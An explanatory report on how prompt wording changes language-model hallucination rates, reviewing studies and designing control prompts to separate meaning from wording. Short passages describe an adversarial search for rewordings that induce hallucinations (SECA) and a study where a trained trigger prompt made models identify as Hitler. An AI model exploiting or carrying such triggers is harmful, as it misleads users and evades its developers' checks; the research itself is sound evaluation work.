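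Suppose a model gives one answer to a question under 19 of 20 prompts and another under the last. For the ambiguity metric, the question counts as changed, just as it would if the answers had split 10 to 10. Self-consistency is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 \approx 0.91$ for the first split and 0.5 for the second. Adding prompts can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so an ambiguity figure needs to be reported with the number of prompts.

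The table covers four of the eight question sets. Each range runs from the lowest model's value to the highest model's, and the standard deviation shows how much accuracy typically differed from its average as the prompt changed.

| Question set | What changed | Versions | Standard deviation of accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six sample questions and answers | 50 | 0.7 to 1.3 points | 14% to 23% |
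| Wiki-FACTOR (Wikipedia facts) | Paraphrased text | 10 | 0.8 to 1.5 points | 37% to 48% |
| Med-HALT (medical exams) | Order of the options | 20 | 0.2 to 1.4 points | 31% to 70% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | Choice of 16 sample claims | 50 | 0.1 to 11.9 points | 1% to 99% |

Ganesh and colleagues report that on Med-HALT, accuracy varied by less than 0.5% while the answers to more than half of the questions changed. Only four of the 16 models meet both conditions. One is Llama 2 13B Chat, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points and whose answers changed on 61% of the questions. The general pattern holds for the other 12 models too. Even the steadiest, Llama 3 8B Instruct, changed its answer on 31% of the questions, and its accuracy was almost the same as Llama 2 13B Chat's.

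The overall rate is usually stable, but FEVER is an exception. Accuracy for Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, perhaps because every question in a run shared the same 16 sample claims. If those claims made the model more likely to answer "true", they would affect the whole test in one direction, so the changes wouldn't cancel out. A system prompt also applies to every question, so rewording it could shift the overall rate in the same way.

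However, most of these variations changed the order or choice of material without rewording it. Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased only one of the eight sets, Wiki-FACTOR, for the main tests, and they didn't check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Some of its 37% to 48% ambiguity may therefore come from models responding correctly to a question whose meaning had changed.

### Persistent errors and prompt-dependent ones

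Ganesh and colleagues use self-consistency to sort questions into three groups. If self-consistency is at least 0.8, the model's answer is stable, and they call it *prompt-agnostic factuality* if it is correct or a *prompt-agnostic error* if it is wrong. If self-consistency is lower, they call the result *randomness*, even when the standard prompt happens to produce the right answer.

Llama 3 8B Instruct persistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier but is much less famous. When a medical question asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, the same model variously chose one, two, three and four. The correct answer is four, so a test with only one ordering of the options might have recorded a correct answer without revealing the inconsistency.

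Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, which makes sense for questions about popular misconceptions. Med-HALT had many more prompt-dependent answers. The models typically scored between 25% and 30% on both sets, but they gave consistently correct answers to only about 15% to 20% of the questions.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. Asking a question several times in different ways can expose the guess about the tooth, but the model will keep naming Rosa Parks until it has a better source. Ganesh and colleagues also tested four scores for detecting hallucinations, including the probability the model assigned to its own answer. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers, but none differed significantly between correct and false ones. They conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. The Med-HALT results support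 this less clearly, because three of the four scores also separated correct answers from false ones.

### Free answers and the option to abstain

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions the models could answer in their own words, and checked the rewordings more carefully. One language model wrote the rewordings and judged whether each still asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program checked that the original and the rewording implied each other. Five people then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these automatic checks on 92% to 98%, depending on the question set. The tested models always chose the most likely next token, to keep random sampling out of the comparison.

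The cancellation in the ten-question example also occurred on a larger scale with GPT-4.1. The model answered 38.3% of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common result across each question's rewordings, 38.4% were correct. About 45 questions changed from correct to not correct, and about 46 changed the other way.

Accuracy changed little for most models, but the hallucination rate sometimes changed much more, because false answers turned into abstentions. The next table compares results on the original SimpleQA questions with the average over their rewordings, as shares of all questions.

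| Model | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% → 37.4% | 50.0% → 48.7% | 11.7% → 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% → 17.4% | 24.4% → 19.1% | 55.8% → 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% → 7.1% | 36.5% → 27.8% | 54.4% → 65.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5.0% → 3.7% | 70.2% → 61.3% | 24.8% → 35.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% → 3.1% | 39.0% → 41.9% | 57.5% → 54.9% |

Rewording lowered Qwen 3 14B's share of false answers by about 9 points, but the rate among attempted answers stayed nearly constant, at 93% before and 94% after. For GPT-4o, the rate among attempted answers went from 55% to 52%, and for GPT-4.1 it stayed at 57%. Rewording mainly changed how often these models answered and had little effect on how often they were right when they did. A tester who saw only Qwen's 9-point drop might credit it to a successful instruction, because the cautious system prompt in the worked example lowered the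 rate by a similar amount, 12 points.

Faghih and colleagues also had seven models write their own rewordings of a question before answering it. They report that this improved performance, measured by accuracy, for six of the seven. As a way to reduce hallucinations, however, the method failed for GPT-3.5 and Qwen 3 8B. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its false answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it abstained much less. Qwen 3 8B gave 1.3 more correct answers and 28 more false ones per hundred questions.

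### A rate that hardly moved

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. Its main measure adds the invented and omitted names, then divides by the number of different names on the model's list and the true list combined. If a paper has four authors and the model gives three names, two of them right, then one name is invented and two are missing out of five, so the rate is 60%. The share of the model's names that are invented is closer to an ordinary hallucination rate, and in this example it is one third.

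DeepSeek-R1 received three versions of the prompt for a sample of 1,004 papers to test its sensitivity to wording. One contained plain task instructions, another emphasized care and support for a researcher's learning, and the third told the model to act as an experienced and decisive expert.

| Measure | Plain | Emotional | Authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented and omitted names (main measure) | 86.4% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
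| Invented names as a share of names given | 83.5% | 83.6% | 84.5% |

Zhong and colleagues calculated five measures, and none changed by more than 1.4 points from the plain version. The model's tendency to do worse on rarely cited papers also stayed about the same. The new versions changed the tone and the model's role as well as the wording, so the small differences are fairly good evidence that this rate is stable.

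The test left the rate little room to move. On papers with at most two citations, the main error rate was above 98% for all three models, so even a much more harmful prompt couldn't have raised it far. The prompt also gave the model no way to abstain, so the rate couldn't fall through abstention, which is how most of Qwen's false answers disappeared. And if DeepSeek-R1 invents different authors for an obscure paper under the plain and emotional prompts, the rate stays the same. Zhong and colleagues compare averages and correlations, which can't show how often that happened.

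### The worst wording

An average over several rewordings can also hide a high rate on one of them. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for rewordings that would make models hallucinate while keeping the question's meaning. In one of their illustrations, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

The study used 347 multiple-choice questions for which every tested model rated the correct option as the most likely. A wrong choice counted as a hallucination if the explanation that followed was false or misrepresented the question. The table gives the share of questions that produced at least one hallucination in 30 tries.

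| Model | Original wording | Rewording found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 37% |

If every question carried the same risk on each of its 30 tries, a risk of about 0.4% per try would produce Qwen's 10%, and about 1.5% would produce its 37%. Under that assumption, the search made hallucinations roughly four times as likely on each try, but they could still be rare. These figures help show how badly an unlucky wording can turn out, but they don't estimate the rate for typical users, who aren't searching for wordings that fail.

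Some of the increase may also come from changes in meaning. Liang and colleagues report that none of the final rewordings changed the meaning, but they checked this with the same language model that had approved the rewordings during the search. When two people reviewed a sample, one rejected 23% of the rewordings that the model had accepted, and the other rejected 32%.

### What makes a rate sensitive to wording?

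Wording probably matters mainly because the model is uncertain about the answer. If two answers have nearly equal probabilities, a small change in the prompt can reverse their order, much as a rounding difference did for Feynman's birthplace. This would explain why the models kept repeating the famous Rosa Parks story but changed their answers about the tooth.

A model can also hold information that it gives only when asked in certain ways. In the authorship study, GPT-4o could name almost no authors for papers with at most two citations. When Zhong and colleagues offered it four complete author lists, it picked the right one about 84% of the time. It picked correctly about 65% of the time in a harder version, where most of the wrong lists differed from the right one only by including a real collaborator of the first author. Faghih and colleagues likewise found many questions that a model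 got wrong in the original wording but right in at least one rewording. They interpret this as knowledge that the model can't reliably retrieve, although a few of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, since the model had several tries.

Vague questions may add to the problem. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions. They called a question safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. They then looked for features of the original question that went with higher risk:

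| Feature of the question | Odds ratio for higher risk |
|---|---|
| Lacks specific detail | 2.4 |
| Has complex clauses | 1.8 |
| Contains a negation | 1.4 |
| Uses rare words | 1.1 |
| Is answerable | 0.33 |

An odds ratio of 2.4 means that the odds of a higher-risk label are 2.4 times as great when the feature is present. For example, if 20% of questions that aren't vague were risky, about 37% of otherwise similar vague questions would be. Rare words made little difference, even though they often confuse human readers.

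These are mostly correlations, and they predict false answers better than sensitivity to wording. A question that GPT-4o gets wrong in all six paraphrases is risky, but rewording it does not change the result. The borderline questions are closer to what Ganesh and colleagues call randomness, but Watson and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, so some of the six would have differed even if the wording had been identical.

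The evidence on question length is mixed. The rewordings that Liang and colleagues found were generally longer than the originals and used a wider vocabulary, and they suggest this may obscure the point of the question. In Watson and colleagues' data, longer questions had a lower risk overall, and risk rose with length only when the model had to write an open-ended answer. Advice to keep questions short therefore has less support than advice to make them specific.

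Search tools add another source of sensitivity to wording because a reworded question can retrieve a different document. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with a search program that matches words. In one case, a model said a bar owner named Tarracino had retired in 1992. Some paraphrases retrieved a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model corrected itself. With others, the model repeated the error. Search improved accuracy overall, but it also made some previously persistent errors depend on the wording of the prompt.

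### Are larger and newer models steadier?

Larger models' grades generally change less when questions are reworded, though how much less depends on the questions. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen 3, measured in billions of parameters (B), with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table gives the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the rewordings.

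| Size | SimpleQA | SimpleQA, with reasoning | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9% | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| 1.7B | 22% | 14% | 23% | 18% |
| 4B | 20% | 19% | 19% | 11% |
| 8B | 16% | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| 14B | 16% | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| 32B | 15% | 21% | 14% | 10% |

Reasoning made all six model sizes steadier on TruthfulQA, but it made four of them less steady on SimpleQA, including the three largest. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and reasoning may not help much when the model lacks the relevant information.

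The smallest model's 9% is weak evidence of stability, because it abstained on 90% of the original questions. Llama 3.1 8B changed grade on only 3% of SimpleQA questions and abstained on 96%. GPT-4.1 Mini changed grade on 7%, compared with 14% for the full GPT-4.1, but gave false answers to about 80% of the questions. All false answers share one grade, so a model can give a different false answer to each wording and still appear stable.

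Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, avoid that problem by comparing the answers themselves. They calculate the share of a question's paraphrases that produce the most common answer. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 23.8%. When they removed about a third of the model's parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model, the average rose to 55.9%, which suggests that size alone doesn't determine stability.

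This is weak evidence, however, because it comes from a company promoting its own compression method and concerns one very small model. In a separate test with 50 factual prompts, compression lowered agreement from 44% to 23%. Flouro and Chadwick also define hallucination as instability, so a false answer that never changes doesn't count. Their own example shows why most researchers would object. When asked for the largest planet, the original model varied between Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, while the compressed model answered "the sun" under six of ten paraphrases.

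The newest models in these tests of reworded factual questions are GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, both from 2025, so the tests don't establish how much rewording affects the leading models of late 2026. A low hallucination rate limits how many questions can be answered falsely under one wording but not another. Gemini 4 Carbon gives false answers to 5% of AA-Omniscience questions under one wording. If its rate were the same under a second wording, at most 10% of the questions could be answered falsely under only one of the two. For Claude Fable 5.1, which gives false answers to about 22% of questions on the same test, the limit would be 44%. Even at 5%, the two wordings could produce entirely different sets of false answers.

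## How can a reworded prompt show whether meaning or words caused the effect?

In the worked example, telling the model to answer only if it is certain lowers the hallucination rate over all questions from 30% to 18%. The drop alone doesn't show that the prompt's meaning caused it, because models sometimes do just as well under instructions unrelated to the task.

### Irrelevant instructions that work

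Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models could tell if one sentence implied another. They wrote more than 30 instructions. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, and some were irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes. Trained on up to 256 examples, the models learned just as fast with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. They did far worse with no instructions, so the instructions helped, but apparently not by explaining the task.

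Without examples, T0++, a model already trained to follow instructions, scored 78% when a proper instruction asked whether the second sentence was justified. It also scored 78% when the instruction asked whether the text was grammatical, although a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%. When the instruction was a complaint about Middle English inflections, T0++ scored 72%. These are striking individual cases, but on average T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with the other kinds.

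Two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" may make the task clear enough without an instruction. But nothing in an ordinary factual question suggests abstaining, so the question alone can't explain the drop in the worked example. The prompt must have caused the drop, though not necessarily through its meaning.

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts with no apparent connection to the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates, often with a mysterious or ritual tone, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "equation" for mathematics. The five best candidates served as examples for the next 24, and this continued for three rounds. The researchers then tested the best prompt on new questions.

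Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven question sets with these unrelated prompts, 68.0% with prompts that another program had optimized for each task, and 60.1% with the best of seven general-purpose prompts. The three smaller models did about as well with the unrelated prompts as with the best alternative.

Even gibberish prompts could raise a model's score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with prompts made mostly of meaningless strings, 54.4% with readable unrelated prompts and 41.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. But the gibberish prompts kept a few English words of instruction on answering the question and formatting the answer, which may have produced some of the gain. The search also picked the best of dozens of candidates, so the result shows only that some unrelated prompts help.

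Another experiment by Batorski and colleagues points towards meaning. They looked for prompts that would make a model always choose the first option without telling it to. Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option on 99.7% of GPQA questions with readable prompts, but on only 56.7% with gibberish. The instructions for writing the readable prompts had suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path", which hint at the first option in other words, and the model seems to have responded to that hint.

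### Single words that change the results

Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, tested whether individual words can affect a model regardless of the sentence's meaning. They used models trained on FLAN, a collection of instruction templates, and looked for nouns characteristic of particular tasks in those templates. They then added an instruction that should make no difference: "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text." They replaced "text" with other nouns, some characteristic of the templates and some not.

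The table shows the accuracy of their largest model, FLAN-UL2, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each figure for a noun is an average over ten synonyms of "unrelated".

| Noun in the added phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added phrase | 53.1% |
| "messages" | 52.5% |
| "answers" | 51.9% |
| "definitions" | 43.8% |
| "sentences" | 31.6% |
| "questions" | 18.0% |

Telling a model to avoid generating unrelated questions doesn't make most of the test questions harder. Still, the drop in score probably overstates the loss of knowledge. MMLU offers four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 18% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid option. Suzuki and colleagues graded by exact match, which marks such responses wrong. The word "questions" may have led the model to start a different task, such as writing questions. These are also older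 models, trained on a narrow set of templates.

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) ended trivia questions with phrases that expressed more or less confidence. GPT-3 got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% right after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Zhou and colleagues also found that, in a popular collection of training text, expressions of certainty tended to appear with questions and expressions of uncertainty with answers, so GPT-3 may have been imitating those patterns. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 79% after confident phrases and 82% after hedged ones.

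### Three explanations of one drop

The fall from 30% to 18% could have at least three causes:

- **Meaning.** The model follows the instruction and withholds answers it is unsure of.
- **Particular words.** Words such as "certain" make cautious replies more likely because of the texts in which they appeared during training, whatever the prompt says about certainty.
- **Any change of text.** The baseline happens to be a bad wording, and almost any other prompt would lower the rate.

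The last explanation is plausible because, in the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, rewording the questions alone lowered Qwen 3 14B's share of false answers by about 9 percentage points.

Models represent both the wording and the meaning of a sentence. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of models represent sentences internally. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences. It fell only to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when it received the original words in scrambled order. In the models' first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. Either wording or meaning could therefore affect an answer, and only an experiment can show which one does.

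### The three controls

To distinguish the explanations, the tester adds three prompts to the original two and runs the same 1,000 questions under each.

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Baseline | You are a helpful assistant. Answer the user's question. |
| Reworded baseline | Act as a useful aide. Reply to each query. |
| Treatment | Answer only if you are certain. If you are not certain, say you do not know. |
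| Low-overlap paraphrase | Give a response solely when fully confident about it. Whenever any doubt remains, admit your ignorance. |
| Reversed-meaning control | Answer even if you are not certain. If you do not know, say you are certain. |

The reworded baseline has the same meaning as the baseline, so comparing the two measures the effect of rewording alone. It should differ in wording from the baseline about as much as the low-overlap paraphrase differs from the treatment. If the tester changes only one word of the baseline, a stable hallucination rate is weak evidence that a complete rewrite would also have no effect.

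The low-overlap paraphrase expresses the same request for caution as the treatment prompt without using any of its words. The tester also has to check that the two prompts mean the same thing, since a loose paraphrase can set a different standard of confidence.

The reversed-meaning control replaces "only" with "even" and rearranges the treatment's other 15 words. The word "certain" still occurs twice, but the prompt now encourages guessing. All the prompts with a cautious or reversed meaning have 16 words, so length can't explain differences among them.

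Length could still explain a difference between these prompts and the two baselines, which have nine words each. The padded baseline described earlier can test this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used two control prompts with as many tokens as the instruction under study. Both changed how the models represented true and false statements internally, though less than the instruction did. Extra text can therefore have some effect even without the relevant instruction.

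### What each explanation predicts

The table gives invented hallucination rates, in percent of all questions, that each explanation would predict if it were the whole story.

| Prompt | Meaning | Particular words | Any change of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reworded baseline | 29 | 30 | 19 |
| Treatment | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Low-overlap paraphrase | 19 | 29 | 19 |
| Reversed-meaning control | 33 | 19 | 19 |

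The one-point differences are meant to represent chance variation. The 33 is higher than the baseline because a model that follows the reversed instruction guesses where it used to abstain. The increase is small because the model already answers most questions with the baseline prompt.

All three explanations predict the same rates for the baseline and the treatment, so a study with only those two prompts can't distinguish them, however many questions it uses. Each control separates one explanation from the other two:

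- Comparing the baseline with the reworded baseline tests the "any change" explanation, which predicts a drop of 11 points where the others predict almost none.
- Comparing the treatment with the low-overlap paraphrase tests the "particular words" explanation, which predicts that the effect will nearly vanish. The others predict that it will survive.
- Comparing the baseline with the reversed-meaning control tests the "meaning" explanation, which predicts a slight rise. The others predict a drop of 11 points.

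If the tester runs only the low-overlap paraphrase and gets 19%, the result fits two explanations. Meaning may have caused the effect, since the rate stayed the same when the words changed, or any change of text may lower the rate. Running the reworded baseline can distinguish the two. A rate near 29% supports meaning, and a rate near 19% supports the "any change" explanation.

If the explanations are as clear-cut as in the table, any two of the controls are enough to tell all three explanations apart. The third control is useful because real results may not match any column.

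### Results that fit none of the columns

Suppose the hallucination rate is 30% with the reworded baseline and 19% with both the low-overlap paraphrase and the reversed-meaning control. Rewording alone has no effect, the original words aren't necessary, and reversing the instruction makes no difference. The model may be reacting to the topic, and any mention of certainty, whether for or against it and however worded, might make the model more cautious.

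In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers trained models on risky advice under system prompts that contained an invented token for quarantine. Misbehavior often returned when they negated the training prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. The paper concludes that the model responds to the token more than to its meaning in context. But the synonyms had an effect without the token, so an association with the topic of quarantine may explain the results better.

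An earlier experiment, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gave the opposite result. Training with a system prompt that described a bad behavior reduced that behavior once the prompt was removed. A placebo prompt with very similar wording didn't have this effect, as the "meaning" explanation predicts for a reversed-meaning control. Both experiments used the prompts during training, so they illustrate the method but don't show how a cautious prompt will affect hallucinations.

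The effect may also have more than one cause. Suppose the five prompts, in the order of the table, give 30, 28, 18, 23 and 28. Let $r$ be the effect of rewording alone, $m$ the effect of the cautious meaning and $w$ the effect of the particular words, and assume that the three simply add up. Then

$$r = 28-30 = -2, \qquad r+m = 23-30 = -7, \qquad r+m+w = 18-30 = -12$$

so $m$ and $w$ are both −5. Meaning and words each account for 5 of the 12 points, and rewording accounts for the other 2.

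The reversed-meaning control is easy to misread here. Its rate of 28 equals that of the reworded baseline, as if the words had no effect. In fact, the words may lower the rate by 5 points while the reversed meaning raises it by 5. To find out, the tester can add a prompt that reverses the meaning in new words, such as "Always offer a guess, and sound confident about it." If the effects add up and the reversed meaning is worth 5 points in the other direction, the four rates should be:

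| | Original words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious meaning | 18 | 23 |
| Reversed meaning | 28 | 33 |

The original words lower the rate by 5 points in both rows, and the cautious meaning lowers it by 10 points in both columns compared with the reversed meaning. If the original words lowered the rate only in the top row, their effect would depend on the meaning, and the 12 points could not sensibly be divided between words and meaning.

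### When the paraphrase is harder to follow

A paraphrase that shares few words with the original can fail to produce the same effect, even when people agree that the two mean the same thing. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length, from 5 to 12 words, and phrased the requirement in several ways. A program counted the words, so no grader had to interpret the answers. Across nine models and 100 tasks, the share of answers with the right length depended heavily on the phrasing.

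| Instruction | Right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly *N* words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly *N* words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N*. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N*. | 33.8% |

The third instruction is positive but did nearly as badly as the one containing "avoid", which suggests that negative phrasing alone doesn't explain the results. A tester who compared only the first and last instructions would miss this and might blame the word "avoid", or negative phrasing in general. Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to a combination of length, the position of the number and sentence structure.

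A cautious prompt could lose its effect in the same way. If the low-overlap paraphrase gives 29%, the treatment may have worked through its particular words, or the model may have followed the meaning of both prompts but applied the paraphrase less reliably. The example paraphrase is also weak because it asks the model to "admit your ignorance", while the treatment supplies a phrase to use. It would help to test several paraphrases with different structures. If all of them give about 29%, awkward phrasing is a less likely explanation, and if one gives 19%, the treatment's particular words can't be necessary.

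Small edits can also have larger effects than a full rewording. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained with a prompt that asked them to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. With that prompt, the models identified themselves as Hitler 90% of the time, and slight paraphrases also produced high rates. When the researchers deleted only "well-known" or "20th-century", no model identified itself as Hitler. Either deletion changes what the prompt asks for, so the number of words two prompts share is a poor guide to whether they will have the same effect.

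### When the model misreads the reversal

The reversed-meaning control depends on the model detecting the reversal, which it may not do. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added negations to questions that models had answered correctly. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same (for example, "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?"). GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

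A model that misses the reversal will treat the control as a copy of the treatment and hallucinate at a rate near 19%. The result will look like evidence for the "particular words" explanation, even if the model understood the treatment. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models can register a negation internally and still give the wrong output. Even when a model named a bird as an animal that cannot fly, the negation had usually weakened its preference for that answer.

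Larger models are generally better at following reversed instructions. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect option in a reading test. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the correct option on 95.7% of the questions it could answer correctly under the normal instruction. The 27-billion-parameter model did so on only 4.2%. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model ignored an instruction to double its answers more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

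A model may also understand a reversed instruction but refuse to follow it. The instruction in the example control is to claim certainty the model doesn't have, which conflicts with training in honesty. A refusal might leave the rate near 30%, close to the 33% expected if meaning caused the effect.

If the prompt that reverses the meaning in new words raises the rate to 33% while the control with the original words gives 19%, the model can follow an instruction to guess, but the original words probably make that instruction harder to follow. If neither prompt raises the rate, the model may be refusing or misreading both, and the tester needs to try a milder reversal, such as "Answer even if you are not certain", before drawing a conclusion about the words.

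## Can two prompts share a meaning and almost no words?

A low-overlap paraphrase can separate the effect of meaning from the effect of words only if it changes nearly all the words and none of the meaning. Paraphrases of short everyday sentences come close to this. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. One of its examples is "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which share no words.

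Even this pair isn't an exact match, because "stop" implies that the listener is already postponing something. An earlier paper, *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), ends the same example with "what you have to do". People seek to do many things they don't have to do, so the two versions can't both mean exactly "Avoid procrastination". Such differences rarely matter in conversation, but in a hallucination test a slightly stricter instruction could produce many more abstentions.

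### Measuring overlap

The most common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in each text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The treatment prompt in the running example is "Answer only if you are certain. If you are not certain, say you do not know." It has 16 words, 10 of them distinct. Here are two prompts to compare with it:

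> Withhold a reply unless fully confident; otherwise admit ignorance.

> Answer even if you are not certain. Do not say you do not know.

The first prompt has nine distinct words and shares none of them with the treatment, so its overlap is 0/19, or 0. The second has ten distinct words and shares nine of them with the treatment. The second prompt and the treatment have 11 distinct words between them, so their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, even though they have opposite meanings.

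The Jaccard index ignores word order and repetition. Other formulas take them into account or use a different denominator, and they give different figures for the same prompts:

| Formula | "Withhold a reply…" | "Answer even if…" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words over all distinct words | 0 | 0.82 |
| Shared two-word sequences over all distinct ones | 0 | 0.53 |
| Shared words over distinct words in the shorter prompt | 0 | 0.90 |
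| Shared words over all distinct words, leaving out function words | 0 | 1.00 |
| Words edited, as a fraction of the longer prompt | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The last row counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the treatment into the other prompt. The reversed prompt takes six, which gives 6/16, or 0.38. A high figure means that the prompts are different in this row but similar in the other rows.

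Function words are grammatical words such as "if", "you" and "are". Testers sometimes remove them because they occur in almost every text. But a list of function words may also include "not", "only" and "even", which reverse the meaning here. With all the listed words removed, both prompts contain only "answer", "certain", "say" and "know", so their overlap is perfect.

Counting function words in the overlap can make unrelated prompts look similar. "If you are hungry, say what you do not eat" has an overlap of 0.46 with the treatment, higher than the average of 0.38 that *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports between rewordings of the same instructions.

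The overlap also depends on whether the tester reduces words to their stems. "Avoid answering when unsure and admit to knowing nothing" shares no exact words with the treatment, but reducing "answering" to "answer" and "knowing" to "know" raises the overlap from 0 to 2/17, or 0.12.

A model's tokenizer, the program that splits its input text into tokens, may treat "If" and "if" as different tokens, count punctuation marks as tokens, and split "uncertain" into "un" and "certain". If every word in the example prompts is one token, and capitals and punctuation count, the reversed prompt's overlap with the treatment falls to 10/15, or 0.67. The paraphrase's overlap rises to 1/23, or 0.04, because the paraphrase and the treatment both end with a full stop.

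A published threshold is therefore hard to interpret without its exact formula. Faghih and colleagues discarded near-copies by requiring an overlap below 0.8, where overlap is the number of shared word tokens divided by the length of the shorter text. The reversed prompt scores 9/10 and is discarded if repeated words count once, but it scores 11/14, or 0.79, and is kept if repeats count separately.

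*When Safety Blocks Sense* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) compared characters and accepted rewritten prompts with a Jaccard index of up to 0.90. That limit is very loose for single letters, because most English sentences use most of the common letters. "Withhold a reply…" shares no words with the treatment but scores 0.75 against it.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

Low overlap shows only that the words changed, so researchers check the meaning separately, most directly by asking people. Subasic and colleagues did this with prompts for language models that grade other models' answers. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each prompt, and three people rated whether each pair of prompts required the same task. The average score was 76 out of 100, and the raters agreed well (kappa of 0.78).

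So the raters agreed only that the prompts were close in meaning, not that they were identical. For example, one original prompt asks whether a response is understandable, and a rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal paragraph might be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

A more demanding check is to have people follow the prompts. Subasic and colleagues hired ten annotators to grade 650 items under the different wordings. The annotators' agreement was 0.80 on a version of kappa for several raters. The five models averaged 0.40 across the wordings and 0.89 when they repeated a single prompt. People applied the different wordings in much the same way, so changes in meaning probably don't explain most of the models' disagreement.

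Another approach uses entailment, where one statement follows from another. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) treats two sentences as having the same meaning if each entails the other. Checking both directions matters because "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the second sentence could be about a poodle. Entailment between prompts can also run in only one direction. A model that obeys "Answer only if you are 99% sure" also obeys "Answer only if you are 90% sure", but a model that obeys the second instruction may break the first.

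Software can test entailment automatically. Faghih and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. But such software usually compares statements, and an instruction is neither true nor false. A tester may get better results by first rewriting each prompt as a statement, such as "The model answers only if it is certain". Two prompts that differ slightly in strictness could still pass the threshold.

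Embedding similarity is easier to calculate. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. The score may partly reflect shared words. *PTEB* (2025), which tests embedding programs on paraphrased text, suggests that some high-scoring programs rely on shortcuts in the tokens. If so, they could score the reversed prompt higher than a faithful paraphrase.

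Embedding similarity also failed to predict model behavior in the study by Subasic and colleagues. The rewordings had an average similarity of 0.93, and the correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11, which was not statistically significant. Most similarities were between 0.92 and 0.95, and such a narrow range would hide all but a strong relationship. Still, the result suggests that a rewording that scores 0.95 is no more likely to produce agreement than one that scores 0.92.

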